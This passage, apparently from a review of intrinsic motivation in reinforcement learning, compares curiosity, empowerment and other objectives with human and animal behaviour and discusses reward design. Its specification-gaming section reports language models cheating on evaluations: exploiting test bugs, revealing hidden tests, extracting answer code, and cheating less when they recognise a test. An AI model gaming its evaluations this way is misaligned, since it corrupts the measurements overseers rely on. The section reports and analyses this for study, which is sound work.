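The Atari recordings come from *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), for which four amateurs who already knew the games played mostly in 15-minute sessions. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, but holding the key down kept it running. Zhang and colleagues designed this to get the best possible play. Their players averaged 38,715 points in Montezuma's Revenge, about eight times the usual human average. In eight of the 20 recorded games, the best scores were comparable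 to world records or better.

The Minecraft players had an explicit incentive. On the public server run for *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019), players chose a task and earned in-game currency in proportion to their reward. Those who chose to chop trees started in a forest with an iron axe and finished after collecting 64 units of wood.

"Human similarity" in this study therefore means similarity to people who were mostly trying to do well at the game. That may explain why task reward does so well in Montezuma's Revenge. Skilled players get deep into the building, and an agent that scores highly has probably reached some of the same rooms. The players' focus on scoring also makes the published result for input entropy somewhat more impressive, because recordings of such players should favour task reward.

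These recordings are weak evidence of what people do when nobody gives them a goal. Guss and colleagues also recorded ordinary survival play, where players set their own goals and earned currency only for time spent playing. Comparing agents with the survival recordings would be a better test of whether intrinsic objectives describe human behaviour. So would an experiment that gives players no goal and hides the score. Lidayan, Du and colleagues later ran such an experiment in a game similar to Minecraft (*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, 2025).

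### Training on curiosity or on task reward

No agent in the study learned from an empowerment reward, and the curiosity rewards are related to input entropy but calculated differently. The correlations therefore can't show that training on one of these objectives would make an agent play more like a person. In Minecraft, for example, an agent trained on input entropy might just spin the camera.

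The same appendix allows a more direct comparison, between agents that learned from different rewards. These are their human similarity scores, multiplied by 10,000:

| Game | Random | PPO, task reward alone | ICM alone | RND alone | ICM and task reward | RND and task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 247 | 317 | 346 | 346 | 346 | 263 |
| Seaquest | 31 | 15 | 34 | 35 | 37 | 32 |
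| Montezuma's Revenge | 69 | 70 | 63 | 81 | 75 | 120 |

Agents trained on curiosity alone overlapped more with the human players than PPO did in five of the six comparisons. Adding curiosity to the task reward also increased the overlap in five of the six. Adding the task reward to curiosity increased the overlap in three comparisons, reduced it in two and left it unchanged in one.

This is better evidence for curiosity than the correlations are, because it compares the results of training and doesn't involve the agent that does nothing. It is still weak evidence against task reward as an objective. In Montezuma's Revenge, PPO earned no more than the random agent, so its low overlap there reflects a failure to learn the task. In Seaquest, PPO did learn and earned about five times as much as the random agent, but it saw only half as much of what the human players saw. An agent can evidently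 learn to score while encountering few of the situations people meet.

The table has one value for each agent and game, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers trained the same agents again. The overlap measure also still favours agents that see more situations. The study does show that curiosity rewards usually led these agents to more of the situations that skilled players met than PPO reached with task reward alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that was by far the closest match to skilled players had both curiosity and task rewards.

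## Other evidence on what drives human and animal behaviour

Counting the images that agents and people have in common can't show what the people were trying to achieve. Experiments provide better evidence because researchers can control what people know and what they stand to gain, then test which objective best predicts their choices. The result still depends on an assumption about how people turn an objective into choices.

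### Why behaviour alone doesn't identify an objective

Suppose Ana walks the long way to work every day. She may enjoy walking and plan well. She may hate walking and plan so badly that she always picks the route she likes least. Or she may have no preference and follow a habit. All three explanations fit every walk she takes, so watching her for another year wouldn't show which one is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state this problem as a theorem. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The person's policy is then

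$$\pi = p(R)$$

For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to $\pi$, because a planner can return $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Observing the policy alone therefore does not rule out any reward function.

The obvious reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, because three of the simplest explanations are absurd:

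| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Returns $\pi$ whatever the reward |
| 1 for each action that $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each action that $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward |

A short program can build any of these pairs from the policy, so they are hardly more complex than the policy itself. A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases takes longer to write down. Even a realistic pair has a twin of about the same complexity, in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. A preference for simplicity can't settle whether Ana loves walking or hates it. (The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language for measuring complexity, and nobody has an agreed definition of one.)

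Some ambiguities in inferring a person's rewards from their behaviour, such as the rewards' overall scale, are harmless. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments removes others. The ambiguity between planning and reward remains because the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers have to make assumptions about planning or reward that they can't get from observation.

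An experiment can therefore compare objectives only if the researchers first choose a list of candidates and specify how an agent would pursue them. The result applies only to that list, but the candidates lead to different predictions, and some of them fail.

### A search for money with a random detour

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a test in which several intrinsic objectives lead to different behaviour. Participants saw an image with three disks below it, and clicking a disk brought up another image. They had to reach any one of three goal images, which paid 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and to do this five times. They didn't know how many images there were (61) or how they were connected.

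Six images formed the route to the goals, and wrong turns led to two "trap" images from which the player had to start the route again. The important part was a detour at the fourth image, where one disk led into a region of 50 images. In that region, two of the three disks took the player to another of its images at random, and the third always led back to the route.

The region works like the switchable television in Burda and colleagues' maze. An agent seeking information gain eventually loses interest in it. An agent seeking novelty, meaning images it has rarely seen, stays interested for much longer, because in a hundred jumps it sees each of the 50 images only twice on average, while it sees the images on the route in every round.

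The researchers arranged the probabilities so that everyone would find the same goal location, and randomly chose its value for each person. Of the 57 participants analysed, 21 found 2 francs there, 19 found 3 and 17 found 4. People who had found only 2 francs had a good reason to keep looking, and they searched longest in the later rounds. They kept returning to the random region, and their searches got no shorter from the second round to the fifth. Some people who had found 4 francs also went back there, although they knew no goal paid more.

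Forgetting the way is an unlikely explanation. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 participants could draw the whole route from the traps to the last image before the goal, and at least three quarters drew each link correctly.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four models that used the same learning algorithm. Three differed only in their intrinsic reward, which was for novelty, information gain or surprise. The fourth had no intrinsic reward but started with optimistic estimates of the reward from untried actions. The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty model best explained most people's choices, and the information-gain model came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

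The lead over information gain should be interpreted cautiously. The region contains 101 random actions, two at each of its 50 images and one at its entrance. An agent that must learn about each one separately will take a long time to finish, so information gain might also keep it there for much of a session. The models with information gain and surprise also approximately reproduced several of the human patterns. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their models, which have about 30 parameters, as summaries of the data rather than theories of how people think.

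The participants were also looking for money, and going where one has rarely been is a sensible way to search an unknown map for a better goal. *Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study from 2021, also found that novelty best explained people's choices, in an environment where every action had a fixed result. It suggested that people might seek uncertainty instead if asked for an accurate map.

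### Choosing what to learn

A different objective did best when people chose among things to learn. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 people an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, the player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, only one feature varied, and it determined the answer. The second family also had an irrelevant feature. In the third, the answer depended on two features together, and in the fourth it was random.

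**Learning progress** is the change in performance with practice, similar to the improvement in predictions that Schmidhuber proposed as a reward. Someone seeking it should leave both a family they have mastered and the random family. They can't tell a hard rule from no rule by their success rate at a single moment.

Every player first had 15 turns with each family, then 250 turns to spend as they liked. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the other 186 no aim. The players divided their free turns like this:

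| Instructions | Easiest | Second | Third | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for a test | 20.6% | 19.3% | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| None | 33.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% | 23.4% |

Ten and colleagues report that the models that best fitted people's choices included learning progress and a tendency to use success rates to avoid easy activities. On average, though, people didn't seem to be mainly seeking progress. Those who were trying to learn spent the largest share of their time on the random family of activities, which they couldn't learn, perhaps because a low score looked like room for improvement. Those with no instructions favoured the easiest family and spent about a quarter of their time on the random one, the share expected by chance. Learning progress seems to be one influence among several.

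The study gives clearer evidence that some people challenge themselves without being asked. Of the 186 players given no instructions, 52 mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 preparing for a test.

Other experiments support a role for learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move between environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making progress, and they chose the next one based on its novelty and the progress they expected there. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), Poli, Meyer and colleagues found the same two influences in 102 Dutch children who guessed where cartoon characters were hiding.

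Researchers still disagree about how to calculate learning progress. The usual formula counts improvement as positive and decline as negative, but Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that any change in performance should count as progress. If a learner's error rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3, both formulas give 0.2. If it rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the usual formula gives −0.2, which discourages the learner from continuing, while theirs gives 0.2, which encourages it. A sudden rise in errors may mean that the rules have changed and there is something new to learn. They call for experiments that can distinguish between the two formulas.

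### Playing without instructions

The experiments above gave people either a prize or a short menu of activities. Lidayan and colleagues instead gave 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults up to 20 minutes with Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. A video explained the controller, but nobody told the players what to aim for, and the screen showed no score. Players can find food, cut wood, make tools and fight monsters. Some steps require others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal. The researchers counted such steps as achievements but did not show players the count.

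Adults who had more achievements also had higher input entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among children, this held for entropy and empowerment but not for information gain. The researchers suggest that children tried many actions that had no effect, which raised their information gain (a measure based on how often the player had tried each action in each situation) without helping them progress. The information gain result is the least settled, since Lidayan and colleagues had reported in a 2025 preprint that it did not correlate with achievements for adults either.

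The measures partly overlap with achievement, so the correlations don't show that players wanted entropy or empowerment. A "state" in this study includes what the player is carrying, so each new material or tool creates new states and tends to raise entropy. The empowerment score adds up the player's influence in every state, and a state where the player has tried nothing adds almost nothing. Someone who only wanted the best tools would therefore score highly on both measures.

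The way the measures are defined may also explain why entropy rose quickly and then levelled off while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy could guide early exploration and empowerment could guide later exploration. However, if a player visits $n$ states equally often and has the same influence in each, entropy is $\ln n$ and total empowerment is proportional to $n$. Going from 10 states to 20 adds 0.69 nats of entropy, and so does going from 100 to 200, but the second step adds ten times as much empowerment as the first. A player who finds new states at a steady rate would therefore produce the reported pattern without any change of motive.

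The comparison with artificial agents avoids some of these difficulties. Agents trained for a million steps on NovelD, a reward related to information gain, got about as many achievements as the children. Adults did better than both these agents and agents trained on an entropy reward. The entropy agents even had lower entropy, by the researchers' measure, than the other trained agents. The entropy agents worked from the full view of the game, so they may have pursued meaningless variation, such as the exact positions of trees. The researchers trained no agents on empowerment because it required too much computation, so nobody knows whether such agents would have matched the adults. Prior experience may explain some of the adults' advantage, since most of the players had played Minecraft and all of them knew what an axe was for.

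Better evidence that people choose actions because of the options they open comes from Little Alchemy 2, a game where players combine elements such as water and earth to make new ones. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Franziska Brändle and colleagues analysed the choices of 29,493 players. Players favoured combinations that were likely to work, and also those likely to produce elements with many further uses, which offer more empowerment.

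The preference disappeared in a version where players couldn't recognise the elements. This suggests that people judged an element's possibilities from everyday knowledge, which an agent trained from scratch doesn't have.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What people were doing | Objective with the most support |
|---|---|---|
| Modirshanechi and colleagues | Searching for money | Novelty |
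| Ten and colleagues | Choosing which rule to learn | Learning progress, with success rates |
| Poli and colleagues | Moving between noisy environments | Learning progress and novelty |
| Brändle and colleagues | Making new elements | Success and empowerment |
| Lidayan and colleagues | Playing without instructions | Entropy and empowerment (correlations only) |

None of these studies compared all the objectives, so they may disagree partly because they tested different ones. Differences between the tasks explain more of the disagreement. In the monster game, every player had seen each family at least 15 times before choosing freely, which left little novelty to seek. In Little Alchemy 2, every new element is novel, so novelty can't explain why players preferred some new elements to others. The search for money included 50 rarely seen images and gave participants no chance to build anything.

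In *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues used simulations to examine the effect of the task. They generated environments that differed in size, randomness and the connections between states, and trained agents on six intrinsic rewards: novelty, surprise, information gain, a simple form of empowerment, the maximum occupancy principle, and a reward for reaching rare or isolated states. They scored each agent on how many states it discovered, how accurate its model of the environment became, and how evenly it visited the states.

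The ranking of the six rewards changed with the environment and the score. With few exceptions, information gain was best for discovering states and building an accurate model, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly. An agent that combined the two came close to the best result on all three scores in every class of environment. It also did very well at collecting external rewards.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) likewise found that information gain led simulated agents to explore more thoroughly than novelty did. Its agents also combined information gain with empowerment, on the grounds that an agent must learn what its actions do before it can estimate how much influence they give it.

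Gruaz and colleagues propose that experiments on humans give conflicting results because the best way to be curious differs between experiments. This fits the table, but their simulations show only which reward would work best in each setting. The explanation also requires that the same people change what they seek when the setting changes. Gruaz and colleagues point out that their program can generate environments where agents with different intrinsic rewards behave as differently as possible, and researchers could use these to test whether people change in this way.

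Differences between people are another possible cause. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* warns that averaging over a group can conflate separate mechanisms. If half the players sought novelty and the other half sought progress, a model that combined the two might fit the group well even though no single player sought both.

### Flies on a ball

Animals also seek more than food. Gruaz and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys gave up juice to find out about future rewards, which suggests that they valued information. But *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which mice preferred highly variable sights and sounds even when there was nothing left to learn about them. Input entropy explains that preference better than information gain does.

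Kutscher and colleagues' study compares 20 intrinsic objectives with recordings of fruit flies. Earlier experimenters had fixed the heads of nine flies in place and let them walk on a floating ball in the dark. Activity in one small region of the fly's brain weakly predicted whether the fly would turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later.

The researchers put artificial agents in a detailed simulation of a fly's body. Ten times a second, an agent chose one of seven behaviours: walking forward, four kinds of turn, stopping and grooming. A fixed controller then moved the legs. All 20 kinds of agent had the same basic network and training environment, trained for 50 million decisions, and were rewarded only for their intrinsic objective. After training, the researchers turned off learning and placed each agent on a simulated ball in the dark for nine half-hour runs, to match the nine flies.

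Nine of the 20 objectives produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction, unlike real flies. The best overall match was DIAYN, a method of skill discovery whose name stands for "Diversity Is All You Need". Its objective is

$$I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S,Z)$$

where $Z$ is one of 50 skill labels, $S$ is what the agent senses and $A$ is its action. The first term rewards distinguishable skills, as in other skill discovery, and the second rewards varied actions within each skill.

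The main test measured how well a simple classifier could predict the direction of a turn about 8 to 15 seconds ahead, first from internal activity and then from the animal's or agent's movement during the same period. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | From internal activity | From movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up, a curiosity method | 65.4% | 66.3% |

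DIAYN's turns were much more predictable than the flies'. Kutscher and colleagues emphasise the ratio between the two columns, which is 1.10 for both the flies and DIAYN and 0.99 for Never Give Up. Never Give Up's percentages are closer to the flies', however, so which agent better matches the flies depends partly on whether one compares ratios or percentages.

DIAYN did better on two further tests. Individual flies differ in how strongly they favour left or right turns, and DIAYN's skills covered more of this range than the other objectives did. In the flies, the difference in activity between the two sides of the brain region correlated with turning (0.191), and the sum with forward speed (0.429). Pairs of signals inside the DIAYN network had similar correlations (0.153 and 0.413), while the best pair in an untrained copy reached only 0.021 and 0.113.

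What DIAYN learned contributed to the spread of left and right preferences across its runs. Each run used a different skill, but an untrained DIAYN network and another skill-based method followed the same schedule and produced much narrower ranges. Turns can be predictable without being planned, because the network receives the same skill label throughout a run. If one skill tends to turn right, a trace of that label helps predict the next turn. The researchers offer a similar explanation in terms of lasting strategies.

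They also suggest that evolution may favour flies with different fixed habits because the population then explores more of its surroundings, but the experiment doesn't test this. A DIAYN agent is rewarded for making its own 50 skills distinguishable, whereas a fly gets no obvious benefit from walking differently from its neighbours.

The study is also limited to nine flies, one brain region and seven prepared behaviours, so the agents could only walk and groom. An objective might also have failed because the shared training settings suited it badly. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty again, since behaviour can test an objective only together with a way of pursuing it. Still, the test is broader than its predecessor, a 2025 study in which Keller and colleagues trained simulated zebrafish on an intrinsic objective but distinguished only two broad states, activity and passivity.

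### Games with made-up rules

A child crossing a tiled floor may decide to step only on the white tiles, even though no adult rewards this. The rule excludes half the floor, so it reduces the variety of the child's movements and the number of places the child can reach. After a few crossings, the child has little left to learn about the tiles.

The psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz have studied how people at play go to unnecessary trouble for arbitrary rewards. In *Not Playing by the Rules* (2023), they found that four- and five-year-olds took on needless effort when they were playing, even though they acted efficiently when they just had to get something.

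Several objectives can explain part of why a child makes up a game of jumping between white tiles. A child who is getting better at the jumps is making learning progress, and may stop once they are easy. A reward of 1 for each white tile describes the game exactly, but only after the child has chosen the rule. Neither explains why the child chose white tiles rather than, say, hopping backwards. Some researchers build "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals and learn to reach them. Lidayan and colleagues leave comparing such agents with people to future work.

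Their Crafter recordings contain weak evidence that self-made goals matter. Children often talked to themselves while playing, sometimes stating goals such as "I need meat!" Goals made up 21% of children's remarks and 10% of adults'. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often had more achievements per life, with a correlation of 0.80. The sample is small, and the researchers note that keener players may simply have talked more about their goals.

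The same recordings provide no evidence about social motives, because each player explored alone and the researchers excluded anyone who got too much advice from onlookers. That made sense for studying exploration, but people often act for the sake of others. A child may keep playing a game she has already mastered because her friend wants to. Information seeking can explain an interest in gossip, and empowerment can explain a wish for status. But neither formula gives more weight to a friend than to a stranger who is equally informative and equally easy to influence.

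### An evolved mixture of rewards

A defender of reward can argue that evolution gave people many rewards, including some for company, novelty and play. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe a version of this argument in which curiosity comes from maximising external rewards with built-in tendencies that help animals learn in a complex and changing world. The food-box experiment showed how a search for fitness can produce a reward for play. Made-up games might similarly prepare children for situations nobody can foresee, and a taste for company could have helped human ancestors survive.

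This is plausible, and it covers more human behaviour than any single information measure does. But it can fit whatever people do, because it can add a reward for each new motive and adjust the weights afterwards. Knowing that evolution favoured survival and reproduction doesn't determine which rewards to include either. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's goals are certainly not the same as evolution's, and contraception is an everyday example.

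Researchers can test whether a mixture of motives explains behaviour if they fix the weight of each motive in advance. For example, they could estimate how much a child values novelty, progress and company from her choices in several games, then use those weights to predict whether she would leave a new game that she is learning quickly to join a friend in an old one.

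## What the designer still has to specify

Anyone who builds an agent with several motives has to decide how much each one counts. The review *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* illustrates this with an engineer who writes the reward for a dish-washing robot. She might start with the number of clean, unbroken dishes it racks per hour, then decide that delicate glasses and heavy pots should earn more than plates, and that the robot should save energy and make no noise. Each wish adds a term to the reward, and she has to choose the term's weight more or less arbitrarily.

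The weights can also go out of date. Suppose the robot can wash 10 items an hour quietly or 20 noisily, and the engineer subtracts 12 points for each noisy hour. In a home full of glasses worth 3 points each, quiet washing earns 30 and noisy washing earns 60 − 12 = 48, so the robot works fast. She then moves it to a student canteen where dirty plates pile up and nobody minds the noise. The canteen has only plates, worth 1 point each, so quiet washing earns 10 and noisy washing earns 20 − 12 = 8. The robot slows down because the noise penalty still applies.

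The robot in this case adapts well, but to reward weights that no longer match what the engineer wants, so more training on the same reward wouldn't help. Moreno-Bote and colleagues instead blame such failures on the inflexible behaviour that reward maximisation produces.

### Specification gaming

A reward can fail even in the setting its designer had in mind. In specification gaming, an agent scores well on the stated objective without doing what the designer intended. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) mention two well-known examples in *Inverse Reward Design*: a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so it can collect more, and a boat in a racing game that circles for points instead of winning the race.

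Language models now do this often enough to disrupt the tests used to measure them. In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

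The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

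These results don't show which reward, if any, taught the model to cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* links cheating to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model is rewarded for results that can be checked, such as code that passes its tests. Under this kind of training, a model that finds the answer key gets as much reward as one that solves the problem. That explanation is plausible, but METR adds that the wording of instructions and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

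Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. IT Brew reports a rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1% for the same Claude model on a tracker by the security company Gray Swan, and peralice (2026) found about 30% on a third, unfinished benchmark.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice also added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs with cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate in a test may be partly due to the model recognising the test, so it would be weak evidence that the designer had specified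 the task well.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a way to make mistakes in a reward less harmful. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants and interprets it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. In their example, a robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass and forgets about lava. If the robot later meets lava and takes her reward literally, it has no reason to go round.

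**Inverse reward design** is the problem of working back from the written reward to the intended one. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that express what she wants, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(k\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*}\!\cdot\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\,]\big)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a route $\xi$, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The average is over the routes a robot would take in the training environment if it followed $\tilde w$, and $k$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The assumption is that the designer probably wrote a reward that leads to behaviour she would like in that environment. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to turn this assumption into a belief about $w^*$.

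Suppose the designer had to choose between two rewards, one that makes the robot cross one square of grass in training and one that makes it cross five, and she chose the first. With $k = 1$, the probability of that choice is 98% if she dislikes grass (−1 per square) and 2% if she likes it (+1 per square). If the robot initially considered both preferences equally likely, it is now 98% sure that she dislikes grass. The training environment had no lava, so a designer who hates lava would have been just as likely to choose this reward as one who doesn't care about it, and the robot has learned nothing about how she feels about lava.

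The robot also has to use its uncertainty when it plans. Suppose it loses either 0 or 10 points by crossing the lava, with equal probability, and 6 by going round. The average loss from crossing is 5, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava. The researchers' robot goes round because it plans for the worst reward it considers plausible.

In tests on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards, a robot using this method entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava detector and the designer had defined her reward directly on 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Every method had much more difficulty when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could easily label some lava as a target.

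Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst case avoids anything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. The method also requires the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the rewards the robot considers. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values and considered only weighted sums of them, probably none of those sums would express what the designer wants.

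A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), sets out what inverse reward design takes as given: the written reward, the other rewards the designer could have written, and how an agent would behave under each. The robot also needs an initial belief about the true reward. The designer no longer has to remember to account for lava in the reward, but someone still has to supply these inputs and the training environment. Inverse reward design allows for the designer's limits, unlike the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, which chooses a reward to suit a limited learner.

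### The choices inside an intrinsic objective

A designer who uses a formula such as $I[a; s' \mid s]$ doesn't have to set weights for glasses or lava, but must decide what each symbol refers to before a program can calculate it. These decisions can affect behaviour as much as the weights in a task reward.

**Sensors.** In the example of the three rooms, the robot sees the random screen, the card and the lamp through a camera. Suppose Room A also has a four-position dial that does nothing and is out of the camera's view. The designer adds one sensor, which reports the position of the robot's hand. The table gives the scores for one step, in nats, before and after this change. The input entropy scores are for a robot that uses the dial and the switch at random.

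| Room | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, random screen and dial | 0.69 → 2.08 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1.39 |
| B, before looking at the card | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0 → 0 |
| C, lamp and switch | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0 → 0 | 0.69 → 0.69 |

With the hand sensor, the robot in Room A can tell which of four positions it has chosen, so its empowerment there is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats. The sensor adds nothing in Room C, because the lamp already shows what the robot did with the switch. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore leaves the working lamp in Room C for the useless dial in Room A. A robot that maximises input entropy previously had no preference among the rooms for a single step, but now it also prefers Room A. The robot seeking information gain still goes to the card, because it already knows how its hand moves.

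The designer could remove the hand sensor, but the robot may need it to learn to use its hand. She could give the hand sensor less weight than the camera, but then she has to choose weights again, as with the dishes.

**Grouping of inputs.** The designer also has to specify when two inputs count as the same. Suppose a robot can face 12 directions in each of two rooms, and every direction gives a different image. If each image counts separately, the robot can get up to $\ln 12$, or 2.48 nats, of input entropy by turning on the spot in one room. Using both rooms raises this only to 3.18, so the rule mostly rewards spinning. If the program groups images by room, turning on the spot yields nothing, and the robot has to travel between the rooms to score 0.69.

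**Model class and latent variables.** For information gain, the designer has to choose which unknown the agent gains information about. This choice determines whether the random screen ever stops being rewarding. In APD, the designer also has to choose a model. Hafner and colleagues define the preferred inputs by averaging the model's predictions over all its latent variables and parameters.

For example, suppose a light alternates between red and green for ten steps. A model that treats every step as a fair coin toss gives this sequence a probability of 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A second model gives equal weight to two rules, a fair coin and strict alternation, with either colour equally likely to come first. It gives the same sequence a probability of $0.5 \times 1/1024 + 0.5 \times 1/2$, or about 0.25. By adding the alternation rule, the designer has made the alternating light about 256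 times as attractive a target, perhaps without thinking of the rule as a preference.

**Foresight.** The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far an agent will travel to reach a better place. Suppose a robot stands next to a faulty switch that gives the wrong result one time in ten and offers 0.37 nats of empowerment per step. A reliable switch offers 0.69 nats per step, but it is ten steps away and the robot gains no empowerment on the way. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the delay multiplies the reliable switch's value by $0.95^{10}$, making it equivalent to 0.41 nats per step, so the robot goes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is equivalent to only 0.24 nats per step, so the robot stays.

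The designer still has to specify the agent's body and its terminal states. Moreno-Bote and colleagues point out that a simulated four-legged "ant" following the maximum occupancy principle spins and jumps, because its legs allow it to, but can't fly. The same principle would produce different behavior in a body with wings.

The designer also decides what ends a robot's life. If a flat battery stops the robot for good, it loses all of its future score. If a technician always recharges it after 60 steps, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ it loses only about 45% of that score, so it has less reason to look after its battery.

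None of these choices specifies a task, so an intrinsic objective saves the designer from describing every outcome she cares about. But mistakes may be harder to notice. She can inspect a task reward by asking whether she would like the outcomes that score highly. To find out how a hand sensor affects an empowerment score, she has to calculate the score or watch the robot.

### Ways to combine rewards and intrinsic objectives

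Designers most often combine the two by adding an intrinsic bonus to a task reward. They specify the reward, the bonus and the bonus's weight before training starts. Suppose the task gives 1 point every 50 steps, or 0.02 a step, and the bonus is the squared prediction error, which stays at 0.25 a step in front of the random screen. Once the agent can predict everything about its task, any weight above 0.08 makes watching the screen more rewarding than doing the task. An error in the weight is less serious if the bonus fades with experience, because it then mainly lengthens training. Fading doesn't correct an error in the task reward, which remains after the bonus has gone.

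In APD, the designer instead multiplies a general target by exp(reward), the reward factor:

$$\tau(x,z) \propto \tau_{\text{model}}(x,z)\, e^{r(x)}$$

Hafner and colleagues note that the reward factor changes which inputs the agent aims for without affecting the model's latent variables. The designer has to specify the model class and the reward before the agent acts, and the right size for the reward depends on the model. If the model gives the desired input a probability of 0.1 and every other input has a reward of 0, a reward of 1 raises the desired input's share of the target to 23%, a reward of 3 to 69%, and a reward of 5 to 94%.

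If the designer switches to a broader model that gives the desired input a probability of 0.01, the same reward of 5 raises that probability to 60%. Changing the world model can therefore weaken the reward's effect even when the reward stays the same.

Taking the logarithm of the product gives $\ln\tau_{\text{model}}(x,z) + r(x)$ minus a constant, so this scheme also adds the reward to the other terms, much as a bonus does.

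A third option is to let the agent learn without rewards and specify the task later, as with Plan2Explore. At first, the designer has to choose only the intrinsic objective, including its sensors and models, and the environment the agent explores. Hafner and colleagues argue that such learning is worthwhile even if it doesn't serve the current reward, because the knowledge may be useful in later tasks.

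Writing the reward last lets the designer correct a faulty reward and retrain the agent on the experience it has already collected. She can also look at what the agent found before she writes the reward. If it found lava, she will remember to include a penalty, but the agent may already have driven into the lava while exploring.

Mistakes in the exploration itself are harder to repair. If the robot never opened the fridge, a reward for fetching milk won't supply the missing information about what is inside. The designer also still has to get the reward right, since an agent that has learned its environment well may be better at finding loopholes in a badly written reward.

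| Scheme | What the designer writes | When | What an error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward plus bonus | Reward, bonus and the weight between them | Before training | Too much bonus distracts the agent, and too little leaves it unable to find the reward |
| Reward factor in a general target | Model class and a reward of the right size | Before the agent acts | The agent spends too little time on the task, or too little on anything else |
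| Learning first, task later | Intrinsic objective and place to explore, then the reward | In two stages | A wrong reward is cheap to replace, but gaps in experience require more exploration |

### Values chosen from a list

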